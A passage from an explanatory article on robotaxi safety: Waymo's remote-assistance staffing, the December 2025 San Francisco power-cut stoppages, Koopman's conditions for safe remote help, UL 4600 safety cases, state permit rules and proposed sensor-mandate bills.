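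Waymo's other figures set a rough ceiling. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company put the number of remote staff on duty at any time at about 70, for 3,000 cars driving over 4 million miles a week. That is

70 × 168 = 11,760 staff hours a week,

or one hour for every 340 miles. If each answer took a minute and the staff never paused, a car could get an answer at most once every 5.7 miles on average. The true rate is probably far lower, because staff who were always busy could not absorb a sudden rise in requests.

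Waymo is right that a raw count of remote staff sessions would be hard to interpret. It would be more useful to know how often the staff's answers changed what the car did, and how often those answers were wrong. Markey asked for the share of sessions that altered the car's plan, but Waymo withheld it as a trade secret.

### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman doesn't think robotaxis are currently viable for general use without remote staff. For the combination of computer and person to be safe, Koopman says four things have to go right:

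1. The car recognises that it needs help.
2. The helper understands the scene, including anything important that happened before the request.
3. The helper has enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem.
4. The helper gives the right answer, and the company has safeguards to keep dangerous mistakes rare.

Koopman says it is a huge technical challenge for a car to recognise when it needs help, because learned software tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A developer can make the car request help more readily, but each extra request takes up staff time and may leave the car waiting in the road.

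A remote helper may need more than live video to understand the scene. Koopman gives the example of a car that passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. A helper who sees only the view ahead might tell the car to continue.

In response to worries about mistakes, companies point out that the car can reject bad advice. This is a good safeguard when a helper suggests a path and the car detects a cyclist in it. But the car has little basis for rejecting the answer to a question it couldn't work out itself, as when the Waymo in Austin asked whether the bus's signals were active and was told "No".

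Koopman goes too far in also claiming that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of these conditions. Remote staff can help only when the car has time to wait, and some hazards cause a crash within a second or two of appearing. Remote staff could not have prevented the collision with the child in Santa Monica. They were useful only afterwards, when, according to the NTSB, one of them called 911 and gave the car directions to the kerb.

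### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The Voice of San Francisco reported that just over 800 Waymos entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and that Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages there. Each lasted two minutes or more. (Some accounts mistake the number of stoppages for the number of cars.)

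The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, according to the city's transport planning agency, SFCTA. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Somebody had to go and retrieve a car in about 60 cases.

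The cars detected that they might need help. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. Many of their requests for confirmation were therefore probably about junctions they could have crossed unaided. Nobody has reported that staff misunderstood the scenes or gave dangerous answers.

Waymo blamed the backlog on a surge in requests, but the published numbers don't fully explain it. Its cars crossed 7,000 lights in 11 hours, or about 640 an hour. If every crossing had produced one request, and each had taken a minute of staff time, about 11 people would have been busy on average. Waymo had around 70 on duty two months later, though they served every city. So the requests probably came in bursts, took much longer than a minute, or needed staff with a particular certification. Smith suspects that the industry's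 systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate. Some stalled cars were also blocking others, and a queue that treats each car separately would handle that badly.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that, according to the fire department's deputy chief, remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car even when firefighters get through to them.

Remote staffing is easy to plan when cars need help at unrelated times. If 800 cars each ask for help at random, once an hour on average, the hourly total will usually be within about 60 of 800, so staff who can handle 900 requests an hour will almost always keep up. A power cut is a common-cause failure that makes all the cars ask at once, and a company that plans from its usual rate of requests will underestimate the demand.

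Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the power cut had exposed an "operational management failure" and didn't appear to be a software failure in the cars. That distinction is hard to maintain, because engineers had programmed the cars to ask for confirmation. Waymo improved its emergency staffing, though it gave the supervisors no staffing figures, and gave the cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. Fewer requests for confirmation shorten the queue, but people then check fewer of the cars' decisions.

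A bigger emergency could cut the connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over without a connection. There is some reason to doubt this, since many cars stayed in junctions during the power cut while they waited for an answer. Koopman said regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

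Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency responders within 30 seconds. After another traffic breakdown on 4 July, San Francisco's mayor asked the state for tighter rules, KQED reported. The California Senate Transportation Committee's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) analyses a bill that would add requirements for remote assistants and for local technicians who deal with incidents.

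### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks one large claim into smaller ones until each is small enough to test. For example, to claim that a robotaxi won't hit pedestrians on unlit streets, a company might have to show that the car detects a person in dark clothing 40 metres away, never drives too fast to stop within that distance, and slows down when its sensors are dirty. The larger claim fails if any of these is false.

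UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for safety cases, first published in 2020. Koopman was its principal technical contributor. The standard lists hazards and mistakes that a safety case has to address, so that a company can't leave out a topic because nobody thought of it. It also requires independent assessment, and measurements after launch that would reveal a false assumption. It sets no maximum crash rate and requires no particular sensors.

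The power cut shows why those measurements matter. A safety case for Waymo's service would have to assume that staff answer requests quickly enough. A company that tracked the slowest responses, and how they changed with demand, might have found the weakness during a smaller outage. The weakness would not show up in average response times, because nearly all requests arrive on ordinary days.

A safety case can also be persuasive and wrong. The company writes it, chooses much of the evidence and wants to launch. An outside assessor reduces this problem only if they can see the data and are free to object.

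### What Waymo and Tesla have published

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* introduces twelve criteria that the company applies before it releases a safety-relevant software update, enters a new city or deploys a new vehicle. The criteria serve four purposes, and outsiders can check some much more easily than others.

| What the twelve criteria have to show | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| The car meets its stated requirements | Very little, since the detailed requirements and test results are internal |
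| It performs well enough for the service and the location | Crash rates in each city, after launch |
| Waymo has reduced the known risks | Whether failures recur after a recall |
| Monitoring will catch new risks | How long Waymo took to notice a fault |

An internal steering committee and a safety board judge whether the remaining risk is within targets that Waymo set beforehand but doesn't give in the announcement. Waymo says its crash data confirm its predictions. Outsiders can check that the results are good, but they can't check whether they match the predictions without seeing them.

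Waymo has a strong record on crashes but a much weaker one on recurring failures. The criteria are supposed to cover updates like the August 2025 release that led its cars to drive past school buses. The June 2026 update for freeway closures presumably went through the same process, but the cars still entered closed lanes that autumn.

Waymo also paid the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its remote assistance in 2025, including training and daily operations. TÜV SÜD confirmed that the service followed the industry's best practice. The San Francisco backlog came after the audit, in December. An audit of daily operations can't show much about how remote assistance will cope when hundreds of cars need help at once.

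Tesla doesn't appear to have published comparable criteria. Its public argument rests mainly on crash statistics for customers who supervise FSD and on the growing mileage of its robotaxis. In its reply to Markey, Tesla described a system designed to drive safely in "both common and uncommon scenarios" without remote assistance, but offered no evidence for the claim about uncommon ones. Tesla may have a detailed safety case that it keeps private, but outsiders can judge only its results, which so far provide little evidence about serious crashes.

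### What the permits require

No federal agency has to approve a driverless car's software before launch. Companies must meet the ordinary vehicle safety standards, report crashes and recall defective cars. NHTSA also invites them to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, which it doesn't approve or comment on, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains. In January 2026 two members of Congress released a draft of what would be the first federal statute on the safety of self-driving cars, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

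Texas, where Tesla runs most of its robotaxis, requires little of robotaxi operators. Commercial operators have needed state authorization since 28 May 2026 (TxDMV, 2026). To get it, a company must acknowledge in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition, carry a recording device and comply with federal law, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. TxDMV tells police officers that the state can act against an authorized company only if its vehicles operate in a way that could cause serious bodily injury. A car that drove past a stopped school bus might meet that test, but one that only held up traffic probably wouldn't.

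California requires much more. Under its April 2026 rules, companies must submit a safety case covering the car's equipment, intended behaviour, AI, cybersecurity and operation. The DMV evaluates the case and may bring in outside experts. It can refuse or revoke a permit if the car poses an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define. It can restrict where and when a company runs its cars, and how many it runs. In November 2026 it kept Waymo off freeways but let it continue service on city streets.

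A company must also report each time one of its driverless cars gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to move it. The DMV had previously learned of these incidents only from social media and news reports, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The committee described Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit, though the committee's counts of permits vary.

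For an ordinary-sized car, California also requires 50,000 test miles with a driver and another 50,000 without one. This is too little to prove much by itself. After 100,000 miles without an injury crash, a company can be 95% confident only that its rate is below

3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 per million miles,

which is eight times Waymo's human benchmark. The required miles can expose a very bad system, but the safety case has to supply nearly all the evidence that a system is good.

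### What each choice of sensors has to prove

A camera-only safety case has to cover poor visibility in detail. For glare, fog, spray and darkness, the company would need to show how far away the cameras detect a pedestrian and that the car never drives too fast to stop in that distance. It would also need to show how often the car fails to notice that its view is poor, and explain how the car stops safely when several cameras fail together. In that situation, a car with lidar and radar may still be able to find the kerb, while a camera-only car would have to use whatever cameras still work and what it recorded a few seconds earlier.

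Collecting this evidence through driving alone would take a long time. Suppose a robotaxi drives 1% of its miles in poor visibility, and the company limits serious crashes caused by those conditions to a tenth of the overall human rate of 0.21 per million miles. The limit is then 0.021 per million miles overall, or 2.1 per million miles in poor visibility. Even if no such crashes occurred, the company would need about 1.4 million miles in poor visibility to show that it met the limit, and therefore about 140 million miles in total. Repeated track tests would measure detection distances much faster. The company could also narrow its safety claim by not operating in fog.

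A company whose cars use lidar can make a stronger safety case about visibility, but the case must still cover thick fog and dirt that coats every sensor. It is harder to show that the car behaves safely around things it detects but misjudges, such as the utility pole that a Waymo hit in Phoenix. The company would need to show that its software treats unfamiliar objects cautiously, that the car asks for help when it should, and that staff can answer when many cars ask at once. Waymo also checks each planned path separately, but this helps only if the check's rules cover the situation.

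The company would also need to estimate how many kinds of surprise it hasn't yet met. Statisticians have a simple method for this, the Good–Turing estimate, which biologists use to judge how many species a survey has missed:

chance that the next surprise is a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all surprises so far.

If 100 of a fleet's 500 recorded surprises were of kinds that occurred only once, about one in five of the next surprises will be of a new kind. With 10 such surprises instead of 100, the figure is one in 50. This estimate depends on how engineers sort surprises into kinds, and it leaves out surprises that nobody noticed. A regulator would still learn more from it than from a claim to have handled millions of rare situations. Tesla would need the same evidence, since cameras don't make unfamiliar scenes easier to understand.

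### Bills that would require particular sensors

A New Jersey bill would require any fully driverless robotaxi to carry cameras and two other, physically distinct kinds of sensor that keep working if the cameras fail. In practice, the extra sensors would be lidar and radar. A company would also have to drive 50,000 supervised miles in the state before removing its safety drivers. Committees in both houses had advanced the bill by July 2026 (Alvarez, 2026, *New Jersey lawmakers advance robotaxi bill that would bar Tesla's camera-only fleet*). The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla's Robotaxi with one line about sensors* notes that no state has yet enacted such a requirement. A similar bill is pending in New York, according to OECD's *New Jersey Bill Threatens Tesla Robotaxi Deployment Over Sensor Safety Concerns* (2026).

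Tesla's current camera-only robotaxis could not meet the bill's requirement. Its sponsor, Andrew Zwicker, is a physicist who proposed the bill after riding in a Waymo in Phoenix. "This is not anti-Tesla," he said, quoted in Electrek's *New bill would ban Tesla's camera-only Robotaxi, not Waymo*.

The best argument for a law requiring radar and lidar is that inspectors can count a car's sensors in minutes, whereas most states lack the expertise to judge how well a car detects pedestrians in fog. But a car could meet the requirement with a poor radar and lidar that it barely uses. The law also wouldn't stop a car from passing a stopped school bus or driving between cones into a closed lane, as Waymo's lidar-equipped cars have done. A state could instead require every robotaxi to pass track tests in fog, glare and darkness, at the speeds it would drive in those conditions. It could then base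 any ban on Tesla's cars on their test results, and would have little reason to ban them if they passed.
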